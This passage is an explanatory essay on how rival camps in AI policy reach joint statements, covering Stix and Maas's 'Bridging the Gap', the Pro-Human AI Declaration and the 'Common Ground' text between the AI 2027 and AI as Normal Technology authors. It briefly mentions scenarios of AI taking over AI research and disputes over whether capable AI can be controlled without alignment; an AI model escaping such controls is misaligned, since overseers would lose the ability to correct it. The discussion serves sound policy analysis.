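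Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to people who worry about AI's near-term and long-term effects. Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI. Stix and Maas argued that these agreements make sense when the underlying dispute is hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. They compared such agreements to the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with incompatible moral doctrines support the same principles of justice.

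Stix and Maas suggested four subjects on which the two groups could work together:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
- limits on technology that lets authorities shape people's behaviour without their knowledge

Two people could support the same privacy law for different reasons. One might object to companies manipulating their customers today, while the other might fear that a future government could make its values permanent. Stix and Maas warned that policymakers may treat a divided community as a set of interest groups and ignore its expertise.

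*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought together an even wider range of groups. Its supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. These groups can campaign together without agreeing on what is wrong with AI.

The main objection is that these agreements are fragile. Suppose two camps want to delay the release of open models, one because the models can help make weapons and the other because they can produce sexual images of real people. If developers find a reliable way to remove only the ability to produce those images, the second camp loses its reason for the delay. Stix and Maas acknowledge that partners who have never examined their differences may not know when their agreement will break down. They also consider vague principles the worst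 outcome, because people stop discussing their differences and still get no usable policy.

They also warn that two groups that quickly settle on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a different one. A convener who wants a law soon might accept that risk, but one who wants rivals to learn from each other should keep them talking about their reasons.

### A joint text by two sets of rivals

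In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. The two groups disagreed publicly and in detail. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground.

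That July, Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint text, which the two sides rewrote until it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) appeared that November on the blog of the magazine Asterisk. It lists 11 points of agreement and is unusually clear about what remains in dispute.

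| Subject | What both sides accept | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI | AI may outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether such faults will last about a decade or much longer |
| Alignment | It is unsolved and should not be the only defence | Whether other controls would work on far more capable AI |
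| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an explosion in ability or run into bottlenecks |

Both sides also support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that the world would not be normal at all if that happened within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor concede little by accepting the second point, because they don't expect strong AGI within a decade.

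The only change of belief in the text concerns dates. Since publishing their scenario, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. This brought them closer to their rivals, but they attributed the changes to events and improvements to their forecasting model, not to the discussions. Narayanan and Kapoor report no change, and no one withdraws the earlier objections about control or the pace of progress.

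Both sides learned that they disagreed less about the next few years than they had expected. They can now stop arguing about those years and look for evidence on what happens afterwards, and they said they were working on measurements that could show which future was approaching. But they found an agreement that already existed rather than creating one, and part of it may be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious given AI's mathematical results in 2026.

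### When a statement counts as evidence

A joint statement is good evidence that a signatory learned something if that person had publicly rejected one of its specific claims, had something to lose by accepting the claim, and still acts on it months later. It is evidence of learning between rivals only if there is also reason to think an opponent's argument, rather than a new model or an accident, changed the signatory's mind. None of the signatories discussed here clearly meets all these conditions.

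Organisers could make their statements more informative by asking each signatory what they would have refused to sign a year earlier, and why. The comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* come close to answering this. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish common knowledge, a reason that doesn't show whether he had changed his mind. Stephanie Chan, another signatory, wrote of being surprised "again and again" by the speed of progress despite repeatedly updating predictions, which is evidence of learning from the technology rather than from a rival.
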